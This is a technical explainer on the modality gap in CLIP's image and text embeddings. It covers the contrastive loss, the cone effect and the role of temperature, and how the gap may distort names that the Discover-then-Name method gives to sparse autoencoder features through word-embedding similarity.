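# The modality gap in contrastive image-text embeddings and its effect on naming sparse autoencoder features

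## What are contrastive embeddings, sparse autoencoders and feature names?

A contrastive image-text model is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for texts, that turn their inputs into vectors in the same space. Training on captioned images moves each image's vector closer to the vector of its own caption than to those of other captions. The best-known such model is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. To learn what CLIP has learned, researchers often split its vectors into parts with a second, simpler network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and then name each part. Because the space also holds texts, they can find names easily by embedding a long list of words and picking the word whose vector is closest to the part. Whether that word is a good name depends on the geometry of the space and on what kind of object the part is.

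### Two encoders and one sphere

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Its image encoder is a convolutional network or a vision transformer, and its text encoder is a transformer. Each encoder ends in a linear map into a shared d-dimensional space. The model then divides every vector by its length, so every contrastive embedding lies on the unit sphere.

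Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors: cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖). It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Embeddings have length 1, so their cosine is the dot product x·y and their squared distance is 2(1 − x·y). The nearest embedding is therefore also the one with the highest cosine. Sums and differences of embeddings generally don't have length 1, so the nearest of these vectors to a given embedding may not have the highest cosine with it.

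During training the model takes a batch of N pairs (32,768 in CLIP's case) and computes all N × N cosines between images and texts. Each image then poses a multiple-choice question: which of the N texts is its caption? Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, write this image-to-text half of the loss as

L(image→text) = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(x_i·y_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(x_i·y_j / τ) ]

where x_i is the embedding of the i-th image, y_j that of the j-th text, and τ a positive number, the temperature. The other half swaps the roles, so that each text chooses among N images, and the full loss is the average of the two.

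The temperature τ sets how much a small difference in cosine counts. Radford and colleagues let the model learn it, starting from 0.07 and capping the multiplier 1/τ at 100, and training ended at τ = 1/100. At that value, a lead of 0.01 in cosine multiplies the odds of a text by about 2.7, and a lead of 0.05 multiplies them by about 150. Adding the same amount to every cosine in the batch has no effect, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. A caption therefore needs a higher cosine with its image than the other captions have, but that cosine need not be high.

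The trained model can sort images into categories for which it never had labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. To classify an image, one embeds it and the category names, then picks the name with the highest cosine similarity to the image. Radford and colleagues point out that this amounts to a linear classifier without a bias term, whose weights come from the text encoder. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of 1,000 object categories. This is about the same accuracy as ResNet-50, a network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures.

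Two of their observations also apply to naming features, because a naming list usually consists of single words. First, single words were rare among the training texts, most of which were whole sentences. Putting the category name into the template "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 such templates added another 3.5. Second, a single word can be ambiguous. ImageNet uses "crane" for both the bird and the construction machine, and another dataset uses "boxer" for the dog breed, which a text encoder without context represents as an athlete.

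### From coordinates to features

Reading an embedding one coordinate at a time seldom works, for the same reason that single neurons inside a network are hard to read. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in a vision model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to unrelated inputs like these are called polysemantic.

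Superposition is a common explanation for polysemantic neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) used small networks and synthetic data to investigate when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. This can happen if each feature is sparse, meaning present in only a few inputs. Each feature then has its own direction, but the directions share coordinates. The inference is less secure for real models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cautions that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves imply superposition, and Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample. It has a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore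 has the lower loss, even though there is no superposition. Whether or not superposition is the cause, single coordinates are poor candidates for a name.

An SAE looks for better ones. It rebuilds each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to language models, the two steps are

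z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is the input, a vector of d numbers, and b_pre is the pre-encoder bias, a learned vector of the same size. The encoder matrix W_enc has n rows and d columns, with n usually much larger than d, so it produces n scores. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, a rule introduced in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013). The result is z, the list of activations. The decoder matrix W_dec has d rows and n columns and turns z back into x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² and requires no labels.

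The second equation is easier to read column by column, as *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) does: the SAE picks k vectors out of n and adds them up with weights. If d_i is the i-th column of W_dec, then

x̂ = b_pre + Σ_i z_i d_i

with at most k terms that are not zero. The column d_i is the decoder direction of feature i. Gao and colleagues rescale each column to length 1 after every training step, and they report that the surviving activations are almost always positive. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, use the same equations on CLIP, with one SAE for the image and the text embeddings together.

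An older version has no fixed k. It computes z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc), where b_enc is a second bias and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. It also adds a penalty λ‖z‖₁ to the loss, which is the sum of the activations multiplied by a constant λ. This L1 penalty makes most activations zero, but it also makes the remaining ones too small. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of language models, uses TopK to avoid this shrinkage. Shrinkage alone does not affect naming by direction, because the cosine ignores length.

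Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in a large SAE stopped activating altogether. These dead features still have columns in W_dec, and some word is always the closest to each column, so a dead feature can still be given a name. The cosine alone doesn't show that the feature is dead.

### Points and displacements

When a feature is active, the SAE adds some multiple of its decoder direction to b_pre. The decoder direction is therefore a displacement, whereas an embedding is a point on the sphere. The two are easy to confuse because both may have length 1.

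A three-dimensional example shows the difference. Let b_pre = (0.8, 0, 0), and let two features have the directions (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Activating the first with strength 0.6 gives the image embedding A = (0.8, 0.6, 0), and activating the second with the same strength gives B = (0.8, 0, 0.6). Both embeddings have length 1. Their cosine is 0.64 although they share no feature, and all of it comes from b_pre. The cosine between A and its own feature direction is only 0.6, so A is closer in angle to an unrelated image than to the direction that accounts for its entire difference from b_pre.

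Naming by direction compares this kind of displacement with a word's embedding, which is a point. The word's embedding also includes a part it shares with other texts, which has not been subtracted.

What, then, does b_pre absorb? In the SAE of Bricken and colleagues the same bias comes off at the input and goes back on at the output, which amounts to subtracting one fixed vector from all the data. They introduced it after their SAEs had failed on toy problems whose data had a constant offset, and they start it at the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others. Where it should end up follows from a little algebra. Hold the activations fixed and choose the output bias that minimises the squared error. The answer is

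b = μ − Σ_i z̄_i d_i

where μ is the centroid of the data and z̄_i the average activation of feature i. The centroid thus splits into two parts, one in the bias and one in the features. (In the tied version a change of b_pre also changes the activations, so the formula is a guide and not an exact solution.) Because activations are hardly ever negative, their averages do not cancel out, and there is no reason for the learned bias to equal the centroid.

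Without a bias, the SAE has to build the centroid from its decoder directions alone, so μ ≈ Σ_i z̄_i d_i. The squared distance between the two sides is at most the average reconstruction error, so the two sides must be close in any SAE that reconstructs well. For vectors of length 1, the squared length of the centroid equals the average cosine over all pairs, which Liang and colleagues measured as 0.47 among 5,000 embeddings from CLIP's vision transformer. On such data, always reconstructing zero gives a squared error of 1, while always reconstructing μ gives about 0.53. Nearly half of the squared error that a bias-free SAE has to remove therefore comes from μ, which is the same for every image.

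The dictionary can supply that vector in more than one way. In the example, with k = 2, one feature can take the direction (1, 0, 0) and be active on every image. This keeps the vector out of the two specific directions but uses one of the two features that can be active at once. With k = 1, only one feature can be active, so the directions have to be the embeddings themselves, (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6). Every direction then contains a mean component, the part that lies along a centroid and carries no specific information. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) names CLIP features by direction and writes its SAE without a bias. It states that naming a direction is equivalent to naming a reconstruction in which only that feature is active. This is correct without a bias, because the reconstruction is z_i d_i and the cosine does not depend on z_i. With a bias, the reconstruction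 is b_pre + z_i d_i, which points in a different direction from d_i.

Even with a bias, the decoder directions can contain part of the centroid. If b_pre were (0.5, 0, 0), the displacements (0.3, 0.6, 0) and (0.3, 0, 0.6) would also reconstruct A and B perfectly, but both would include part of the centroid. The squared error depends only on the sum of the bias and the displacement, not on how the SAE divides the sum between them. One therefore has to measure how much of the centroid remains in the decoder directions of each SAE.

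### What a name is for

A person learns nothing from seeing that feature 3,412 is active on an X-ray or a street scene until somebody has worked out what the feature stands for. According to Bricken and colleagues, a readable decomposition would let people watch a network for a particular feature, show that the network relies on a given property of the input, or change its behaviour by changing a feature's activation. Yan and colleagues do some of this with coarser labels. They sort features by whether images or texts dominate them, and use the sorting to reduce gender bias in a classifier and to steer an image generator.

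Rao and colleagues provide the clearest case of finding and removing a spurious cue. They trained a classifier on named CLIP features to tell landbirds from waterbirds, using pictures in which every landbird stood on land and every waterbird on water. The test pictures also included waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. When the researchers kept only the features related to birds, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 71.3% on waterbirds on land and from 71.3% to 86.6% on landbirds on water. Accuracy fell by less than two points on each of the two groups that matched the training pictures.

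They also made the opposite edit, removing exactly the bird features, and accuracy on the two difficult groups fell to between 28% and 29%. Someone who relied on names that confused birds with backgrounds would make this second edit while intending the first. Real naming errors will rarely be so thorough, so these figures are a worst case, but they show that the success of an edit depends on accurate feature names.

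Most naming errors are milder. Gao and colleagues recall a language-model feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored highly in an automated test because the test mainly rewarded covering the cases where the feature is active and barely penalized predicting activity in the many cases where it is not. Someone who built a monitor on that name would expect the feature to activate in sentences where it doesn't. A vocabulary can also lack the right word. When Rao and colleagues removed the name of two bridge features from their vocabulary, the features were instead named "prague" and "lisbon", after cities with a prominent bridge of the matching type. These names are misleading to anyone who hasn't seen the pictures that explain them.

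In those cases, the test or the list is at fault, but the geometry of the space could also cause errors even when the right word is on the list. Liang and colleagues found that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy completely separate regions, a separation known as the modality gap. An SAE trained on images learns its directions from the image region, while the candidate names all lie in the text region. The word nearest to a feature may therefore not be a fair name for it.

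## How are image and text embeddings arranged, and why do they stay apart?

Researchers usually describe the modality gap with a single vector, the difference between the centroid of the image embeddings and the centroid of the text embeddings:

Δ = μ_I − μ_T = (1/n) Σ_i x_i − (1/n) Σ_i y_i

This is the gap vector, and its length ‖Δ‖ is the most common measure of the gap. Since embeddings have length 1, ‖Δ‖ can range from 0, when the centroids coincide, to 2, when all image embeddings are at one point of the sphere and all text embeddings are at the opposite point. Liang and colleagues, who first described the gap, computed Δ for 5,000 pairs from MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with human-written captions, and found a length of 0.82 for CLIP. They saw the same kind of separation in models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

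### How far apart is 0.82?

The average cosines within each modality help to interpret this figure. Besides the 0.47 for CLIP's image embeddings, Liang and colleagues report 0.51 for its text embeddings. (A third average from the same experiment, 0.56, belongs to a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, which is not a CLIP model.) Since these averages equal the squared lengths of the centroids, they fit into the expansion

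‖Δ‖² = ‖μ_I‖² + ‖μ_T‖² − 2 μ_I·μ_T

If all three measurements describe the same embeddings, μ_I·μ_T, the average cosine between a randomly chosen image and text, is about 0.15. The average cosine between two unrelated photographs is about 0.47.

However, the embeddings are spread widely around their centroids. The average squared distance of an image embedding from μ_I is 0.53, so an image embedding typically lies about 0.73 from μ_I, which is almost the length of Δ. The two sets can still be completely separate because each spreads over hundreds of dimensions, and Δ is only one direction. If the image embeddings were spread equally in all 512 dimensions, their standard deviation along Δ would be 0.73/√512, or about 0.03, and the centroids would be about 25 standard deviations apart. The real spread is uneven, so 25 is only an illustration.

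### Cones at random initialisation

Liang and colleagues call the high average cosine within one encoder the cone effect, because the encoder's embeddings occupy a narrow cone instead of the whole sphere. Even the least similar pair among their 5,000 images had a positive cosine (0.05), as did the least similar pair of texts (0.01).

These cones exist before training. With random weights, the average cosine was 0.99 for a ResNet, 0.72 for the image transformer and 0.67 for the text transformer, all higher than in the trained networks. The effect also appeared when the researchers fed random noise to untrained networks, although it was weaker for the text transformer (0.41). It can therefore arise without the uneven word frequencies that earlier work on language models had proposed as its cause.

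The main cause of the cone effect is the nonlinearity between layers. When two inputs at right angles pass through a wide layer with random weights, their outputs are still roughly at right angles before the nonlinearity, because positive and negative products of coordinates cancel out. ReLU then sets all negative coordinates to zero, so no product can be negative, and the cosine between the outputs rises to 1/π, about 0.32. A second layer of the same kind raises it to about 0.49. Liang and colleagues prove that a random ReLU layer increases the cosine with high probability if the layer is wide and the inputs are not too similar in direction. In their experiments, networks without a nonlinearity showed little cone effect, while two layers with a sigmoid nonlinearity were enough for an average cosine of 0.99.

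The random weights also determine where the cone points. Twenty-five random initialisations of the same architecture, fed the same data, produced 25 distinct cones. A model with two encoders therefore starts with two cones in different places. In a CLIP model trained from scratch, ‖Δ‖ was 1.19 before the first training step.

### Moving the clouds towards each other

Why does training not bring the cones together? To investigate this, Liang and colleagues took the trained CLIP and moved its embeddings by hand. They subtracted a multiple of Δ from every image embedding, added the same multiple to every text embedding, and rescaled the results to length 1:

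x_i′ = (x_i − λΔ) / ‖x_i − λΔ‖

y_i′ = (y_i + λΔ) / ‖y_i + λΔ‖

The embeddings stay in place at λ = 0, the centroids coincide before the rescaling at λ = 1/2, and larger values move the clouds past each other. For each λ, the researchers measured the remaining distance between the centroids and computed the contrastive loss in batches of 50 pairs.

At CLIP's final temperature of 1/100, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82 and rose as the image and text embeddings moved closer together. The loss had a second, local minimum after the text embeddings had passed to the other side of the image embeddings. At higher temperatures, the rise in loss between these two positions gradually disappeared, and closing the gap lowered the loss.

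The experiment tests only shifts along a single line, starting from embeddings already trained at a temperature of 1/100. The lowest loss on that line may not be the lowest overall, because the embeddings could also be rearranged in ways that no common shift can reproduce.

Fine-tuning removes this restriction because the encoders can change each embedding separately. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on MSCOCO at six temperatures between 1/100 and 1. The final gap was smaller at higher temperatures, and at 1/10 and 1 it shrank greatly or closed.

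They also simulated six image-text pairs on a three-dimensional sphere, with two of the images each closer to the other's caption than to its own. At low temperature, this arrangement reproduced the barrier. The barrier vanished when they corrected the two mismatched pairs, so it required mismatched pairs as well as a low temperature.

### What the centroids leave out

Image and text embeddings can have the same mean but vary in different directions. For example, suppose two image embeddings are at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0), and two text embeddings are at (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0.8, 0, −0.6). Both centroids are (0.8, 0, 0), so the difference between them, Δ, is zero. But the images vary only along the second axis and the texts only along the third. Every image has a cosine of 0.64 with every text, so the model cannot match any image to its caption.

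Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, make the same objection with two clouds that fill the same region but are rotated against each other. They add that ‖Δ‖ does not take into account how much of the sphere a model uses. A distance of 0.8 means less if the embeddings of each modality are themselves far apart. Their alternative, the relative modality gap (RMG), can be written as

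RMG = m / (m + w)

where m is the average distance between matching images and texts, and w the average distance between two embeddings of the same modality. Distance here means (1 − cosine)/2. In the example above, m is 0.18 and w is 0.36, so the RMG is 1/3 even though Δ is zero. A value of 1/2 means that an image is as far from its own caption as two embeddings of the same modality are from each other on average. Some real models exceed this. One that was trained on a large unfiltered web collection had an RMG of 0.60 on MSCOCO.

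Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, also measure how accurately a linear classifier sorts embeddings into images and texts, where 50% is chance. In one experiment, they trained two encoders on identical images. The distance between the centroids rose only from 0 to 0.06, but the accuracy rose from 50% to 100%. (Their formula squares the distance, but the range they give, 0 to 2, fits the unsquared distance.) In 512 dimensions, a small offset is enough to separate two clouds that have hardly any spread in the direction of the offset. The classifier can still miss differences between clouds, because no plane can separate two clouds with exactly the same mean, however different their shapes.

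How much of the distance between an image and its caption comes from the centroids? For matching pairs, the average splits exactly into two parts:

average ‖x_i − y_i‖² = ‖Δ‖² + average ‖(x_i − μ_I) − (y_i − μ_T)‖²

Fahim and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on MSCOCO with the ordinary loss. The average squared distance between matching pairs was 0.82 (coincidentally the same number as the original CLIP's ‖Δ‖). The distance between the centroids was 0.66, so ‖Δ‖² was about 0.44. A common offset therefore accounted for only about half of the squared distance. The rest varied from pair to pair, and subtracting the centroids would not remove it.

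Schrodi and colleagues examined the offset one coordinate at a time. In CLIP, most coordinates had nearly the same mean for images and texts, but a few had very different means, and two of these were enough to separate all images from all texts. This means that Δ lies close to a few of the model's own axes. It doesn't tell us how many directions the gap occupies, because Δ is always a single direction and would have just one nonzero coordinate in suitably rotated axes. These few coordinates also varied widely in one modality and hardly at all in the other, so the image and text distributions differ in shape as well as in mean.

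The same study compared which categories lie close together in each modality. The researchers averaged the embeddings of each category in an image dataset, ranked the categories by closeness, and counted the swaps of adjacent entries needed to turn one modality's ranking into the other's. The share of all possible swaps needed was 0.34 for the ten categories of CIFAR-10 and about 0.50 for datasets with 100 categories. Two random orders would also differ by 0.50 on average, so the result for the larger datasets is surprising for a model that classifies images well. One possible reason is that the measure weights the order of distant and close categories equally, so agreement about the few nearest categories hardly affects it.

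*On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) reports that Levi and Gilboa found that image and text embeddings lie on distinct ellipsoidal shells. Δ records only the difference between the shells' centres, so it does not capture the lengths or orientation of their axes.

The most detailed account of what remains after centring comes from audio. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *COMET*, study CLAP, a family of models that do for sounds and texts what CLIP does for images and texts. They subtracted each modality's centroid and then looked for pairs of directions, one for text and one for audio, along which matching embeddings vary together. To find them, they stacked the centred text embeddings into a matrix T and the centred audio embeddings into a matrix A, and applied a singular value decomposition:

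TᵀA = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of U are the text directions, and the columns of V are the audio directions. The singular values in Σ rank the pairs of directions by how strongly the two modalities vary together.

In a model with 1,024 dimensions, only about the first 100 pairs of directions mattered, and the singular values fell almost to zero beyond them. A steep fall is partly expected because the method puts the strongest pairs first. Only the leading text and audio directions were closely aligned, which is more informative because the method does not constrain the angle between the two directions in a pair. For matching text and audio, the first 100 pairs of directions contributed on average 0.1931 of the 0.1937 that all the paired directions added to the similarity.

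The remaining 924 directions still hold part of each embedding. In the text embeddings, the part within the first 100 directions had an average length of 0.77 and the rest 0.34; in the audio embeddings, the averages were 0.78 and 0.30. The rest therefore makes up roughly an eighth to a sixth of a centred embedding's squared length. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier model in which matching embeddings differ by a constant offset plus Gaussian noise. They think the remainder has more structure than noise would, with a part shared between the modalities and a part private to each. They found a similar pattern in other CLAP models. Their audio data cannot show whether CLIP has a comparable division at a comparable point.

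### Why does training leave a gap?

Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to random initialization, which places image and text embeddings in two separate cones, and to a loss that preserves the distance between them. To test the effect of initialization, they trained two CLIP models from scratch at a temperature of 1/100. One started from the ordinary random initialization. In the other, they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, which reduced the initial distance from 1.19 to 0.04. After training, the distance was 1.30 in the first model and 0.75 in the second. Initialization therefore affects the size of the gap, but the loss does more than preserve an existing distance, because a gap opened even when the embeddings started close together.

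Fahim and colleagues attribute the gap to the contrastive loss itself. In one experiment, they replaced the text encoder with a second image encoder and paired each of 2,048 photographs with itself. Before training, they moved the second encoder's embeddings onto those of the first. The experiment therefore had only one modality, no initial gap and no mismatched pairs. After training had reduced the loss to zero, the two sets of embeddings were perfectly separable.

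The loss can be zero even when there is a gap, because it depends only on differences between cosines. Suppose the temperature is 1/100 and each image's cosine with its matching text is 0.2 higher than with any of the 63 other texts in the batch. The loss is then about 0.0000001, whether the matching cosine is 0.3 or 1, so moving the pairs closer together would barely reduce it. At a higher temperature, the same difference leaves a larger loss, so the pressure to reduce it lasts longer. Zhu and colleagues cite Yaras and colleagues among those who study how temperature affects the persistence of the gap.

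The contrastive loss can also close a gap. When Fahim and colleagues trained CLIP with three-dimensional embeddings on 1,000 image-caption pairs, the image and text embeddings started as separate cones, stretched into arcs, merged into rings and finally spread over the whole sphere. Schrodi and colleagues optimised 1,000 random pairs of eight-dimensional vectors without encoders, and the relative modality gap (RMG) fell from 0.50 to 0.006.

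According to Schrodi and colleagues, the main cause is an information imbalance. A photograph shows far more than its caption mentions, and the image encoder has no information about which details the caption includes. This limits how closely an image can match its caption. Training then reduces the loss mainly by moving images away from the wrong captions, and since the loss never compares two images or two texts, the modalities move apart. The last step is incomplete, because lowering all cosines equally leaves the loss unchanged. They conjecture that a few dimensions lower the wrong cosines without affecting the right ones much.

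Their experiments are stronger than this argument. They generated images of handwritten digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour, and trained small CLIP models on captions that named the digit and between one and five of these attributes. The gap was smaller when the captions named more attributes. With all five, training closed even a large initial gap, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the loss preserves whatever distance the random cones produce. They also trained CLIP models on about 9 million real image-caption pairs, using either the complete captions or a random half or quarter of each. Again, the gap was smaller when the captions contained more information.

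Models trained on filtered web data had smaller gaps than models trained on the unfiltered version, for example a centroid distance of 0.74 instead of 0.90 on MSCOCO. This evidence is weaker because filtering also makes the dataset smaller, and among the models trained on unfiltered data, the one with the smallest dataset had a gap of only 0.73.

The other is a toy example with two images and two texts on a circle, in which a third of the pairs are mismatched. A grid search found the lowest loss with the images at 0° and 42° and the texts at 276° and 126°. This arrangement has a clear gap, but the mismatched pairs do not require one, because an arrangement without a gap also minimizes the loss. The loss is lowest when each point's cosine with its usual partner is ln 2, or about 0.693, higher than its cosine with the other point of the opposite type (at a temperature of 1, which the reported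 angles imply). The difference is 0.692 in the reported arrangement. Placing each text exactly on its usual image, with 72.1° between the two pairs, gives a difference of 0.693 and no gap.

Schrodi and colleagues repeated the experiment with identical photographs, this time giving both encoders the same initial weights, and again found a distance of about 0.06. When they randomly cropped the second photograph in half of the cases, so that one encoder received less information, the distance rose to 0.27.

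Mager and colleagues varied the temperature instead. They trained two image encoders with identical initial weights on handwritten digits. Each pair was two views of the same digit, both randomly rotated, cropped and covered in noise. The final distance was 0.75 at a temperature of 0.01. It fell steadily to 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09, then stayed about the same up to a temperature of 1.

| Experiment | Pairs | Distance before training | Distance after training |
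|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, ordinary start | Photographs and captions | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Liang and colleagues, aligned start | Photographs and captions | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Fahim and colleagues | Identical photographs | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Schrodi and colleagues | Identical photographs | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Schrodi and colleagues | Photographs, with half of the second copies cropped | 0.00 | 0.27 |
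| Mager and colleagues, temperature 0.01 | Two altered views of the same digit | about 0 | 0.75 |
| Mager and colleagues, temperature 0.09 | Two altered views of the same digit | about 0 | 0.07 |

No single proposed cause fits all of these results. Six of the seven runs started with almost no gap and ended with a distance between 0.06 and 0.75, so a gap can form without separate cones at the start. The loss alone produced a distance of only 0.06 when the pairs were identical, small compared with CLIP's 0.82. In the digit experiment, neither view contained systematically more information than the other, so there was no information imbalance in the strict sense, yet the distance reached 0.75. A broader version of the imbalance explanation is consistent with this result, because neither encoder's input was enough to fully predict the other's.

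An imbalance doesn't make a large gap inevitable, either. Mager and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on MSCOCO at different temperatures, which don't change how much the captions leave out. With a learned temperature that started at 0.01, the distance was 0.88. When they raised the temperature to 0.70 during training, the distance fell to 0.02, but the model became much worse at finding the right caption.

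The explanation that fits best is therefore a low temperature combined with pairs that the encoders cannot match perfectly. The simulation with mismatched pairs also supported this. However, this conclusion comes from comparing experiments with different data, networks and embedding sizes, so it is less certain than if a single experiment had varied both factors together.

Mager and colleagues offer a reason why the two factors might interact. As the temperature τ approaches zero, the loss for one image approaches

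(a_max − a_own) / τ

where a_own is the image's cosine with its own caption and a_max its highest cosine with any caption in the batch. If the right caption wins, the loss is zero. If a wrong caption wins, the loss is the margin of the error divided by a very small number. The model can reduce this cost without correcting the error, by moving all cosines closer together.

To illustrate the strength of this incentive, suppose that each image has only one competing caption and τ is 0.01. If an image's cosine with its own caption is 0.02 lower than with the competing caption, its loss is 2.13, and halving all differences between cosines reduces the loss to 1.31. If the cosine with its own caption is 0.05 higher, the loss is 0.007, and halving the differences raises it to 0.079. In a mix of these two kinds of image, halving the differences lowers the total loss unless correctly ranked images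 outnumber the others by more than eleven to one.

This explains why low temperatures lead to a narrow range of cosines, but not why there is a gap. If all images and texts collapsed to one point, every cosine would be 1 and the centroids would coincide. Mager and colleagues also have to assume that the cosines of wrong pairs stay low enough to keep the average below 1. Their better evidence for the role of the loss comes from an experiment in which they let half of the wrong pairs come from the same encoder. At a temperature of 0.01, the distance was then 0.09 instead of 0.75.

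Temperature and gap can also partly substitute for each other, because both affect how confident the model's predictions are. Schrodi and colleagues took a model trained on complete captions and fine-tuned it on quarter captions, which make the right match less certain. The gap grew moderately when the temperature could adapt and considerably more when it was fixed, although the predictions became about equally uncertain in both cases.

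### Does the gap depend on the size of the model?

Studies differ on whether the gap depends on the number of embedding dimensions. Liang and colleagues trained four models from scratch on 3 million image-caption pairs, with 64 to 512 dimensions, and found a gap of 0.34 to 0.35 in every model. Fahim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on MSCOCO after replacing its final layer, and the gap rose from 0.10 with 32 dimensions to 0.31 with 64 and 0.66 with 128. The number of dimensions may therefore matter more in a short fine-tuning run than in training from scratch, but the two studies also used different data.

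In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) trained all 30 combinations of five image encoders (10 to 352 million parameters) and six text encoders (3 to 145 million) on each of two datasets, keeping the embeddings at 512 dimensions. Larger text encoders spread the embeddings of both modalities more evenly over the sphere but left matching images and texts farther apart. They attribute the accompanying loss of zero-shot accuracy to overfitting by the text encoder. When they regularised that encoder more strongly, matching pairs moved closer together again, and the image embeddings remained at least as evenly spread.

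These two trends don't determine whether ‖Δ‖ grows or shrinks. A more even spread tends to shorten both centroid vectors, which limits how far apart they can be. A larger distance between matching images and captions can come from a longer Δ or from differences that vary from pair to pair. A larger text encoder could therefore match images and captions less closely even while the centroids moved towards each other.

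## How are decoder directions named with a list of words?

Rao and colleagues proposed a simple way to name CLIP features from their decoder directions, and others have since adopted it. The method needs no labelled images and no language model. It gives every feature a name, even when no word on the list fits.

### From web images to names

The images come from CC3M, a collection of roughly three million captioned images from the web, but the captions are not used. CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder turns each image into a vector of 1,024 numbers in the shared space, and an SAE with an L1 penalty learns 8,192 features from these vectors. Rao and colleagues tried many training settings and kept the SAE whose reconstructions gave the best zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. This criterion favours SAEs that preserve the image information that can be matched to text embeddings, but it evaluates whole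 reconstructions rather than individual decoder directions.

The candidate names are the 20,000 most frequent English words. If d_i is the decoder direction of feature i and T(v) the text embedding of the word v, the rule is

name(i) = arg max_v cos(d_i, T(v))

The published equation has "arg min" instead of "arg max". Taken literally, it would give each feature the least similar word in the vocabulary. This must be a slip, because the accompanying text says to choose the closest word and the names in the examples fit their pictures. Rao and colleagues repeated the error in a January 2026 blog post about the method.

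The effect of the modality gap on these names depends partly on the set-up. The published equations contain no bias, but they are probably a simplification, because Rao and colleagues trained their SAEs with the set-up of Bricken and colleagues, which has one. The description of the method includes no centring or prompt template. Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues (2025) repeated the work in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* and adapted the original instructions for running the code. In their version, the user computes a normalised embedding of each word and then runs the naming script, again without centring or a template. According to this documentation, the method compares directions learned from images with uncentred embeddings of single words, so it doesn't correct for the gap.

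### How well do the names fit?

The names fit well in the published examples, but Rao and colleagues chose these from the features with high cosines, so they show the method at its best. A feature named "asleep" activates on sleeping animals of several species, and others named "turquoise", "fog" and "sunglasses" activate on matching pictures from four datasets.

A user study covers a less selective sample of features. Rao and colleagues sorted the 8,192 features by the cosine between each feature and its name, and drew five at random from each of the top 2,000, the middle 4,192 and the bottom 2,000. For comparison, they added nine single coordinates of the CLIP embedding, named by CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that works from activations. Each question showed a name and the twelve images that most strongly activated the feature or coordinate, four from each of three datasets. The 22 participants,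 all recruited internally, rated from 1 to 5 whether the images shared a recognisable concept and whether the name described it.

The participants found SAE features more consistent than single coordinates, and they generally rated the names of consistent features highly. Consistency fell as the cosine fell, and features with low cosines did poorly. Some features had a clear common theme but the wrong name.

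The study supports using the cosine to filter out features that have no clear meaning, but its evidence about the names is weaker. Each group had only five features, so one or two odd ones could change the result. Seeing the name next to the images could have suggested a theme to participants. They also saw no other candidate words, so they could approve an acceptable name without knowing that a better one was on the list. The study could therefore miss errors caused by the modality gap, which could replace the best word with a merely related one. The comparison with single coordinates doesn't isolate the effect of the naming method, because the units also differed.

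Rao and colleagues also tested the names against the labels in SUN Attributes, a dataset of scene photographs labelled with 102 attributes. They used these attributes as the vocabulary, discarded features that never activated or had a low cosine similarity with their name, and merged features with the same name by taking the strongest activation. They then used separate images to choose an activation threshold for each attribute, and scored the predicted attributes with the Jaccard index, which is the number of correctly predicted attributes divided by the number that appear in either the prediction or the labels.

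The average was 18.3%. Comparing the image embedding with the text embedding of each attribute, without an SAE, gave 22.0%. If an image has ten attributes and the method predicts ten, a score of 18.3% corresponds to about three correct predictions and 22.0% to about three and a half. An earlier method that also represents images by named concepts scored 15.7% in a similar test. The named features therefore carry some information about the attributes, but less than the original embeddings do. The score combines errors in the names with errors in the features, so it does not give an error rate for the names alone.

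The baseline score also provides little information about the gap. If the gap lowered the cosine between every image and a given attribute by 0.2, the threshold that the researchers fit to the labels for that attribute would also be 0.2 lower, and the predictions would stay the same. Naming has no such adjustment, because it compares different words for the same feature.

### What does the word list change?

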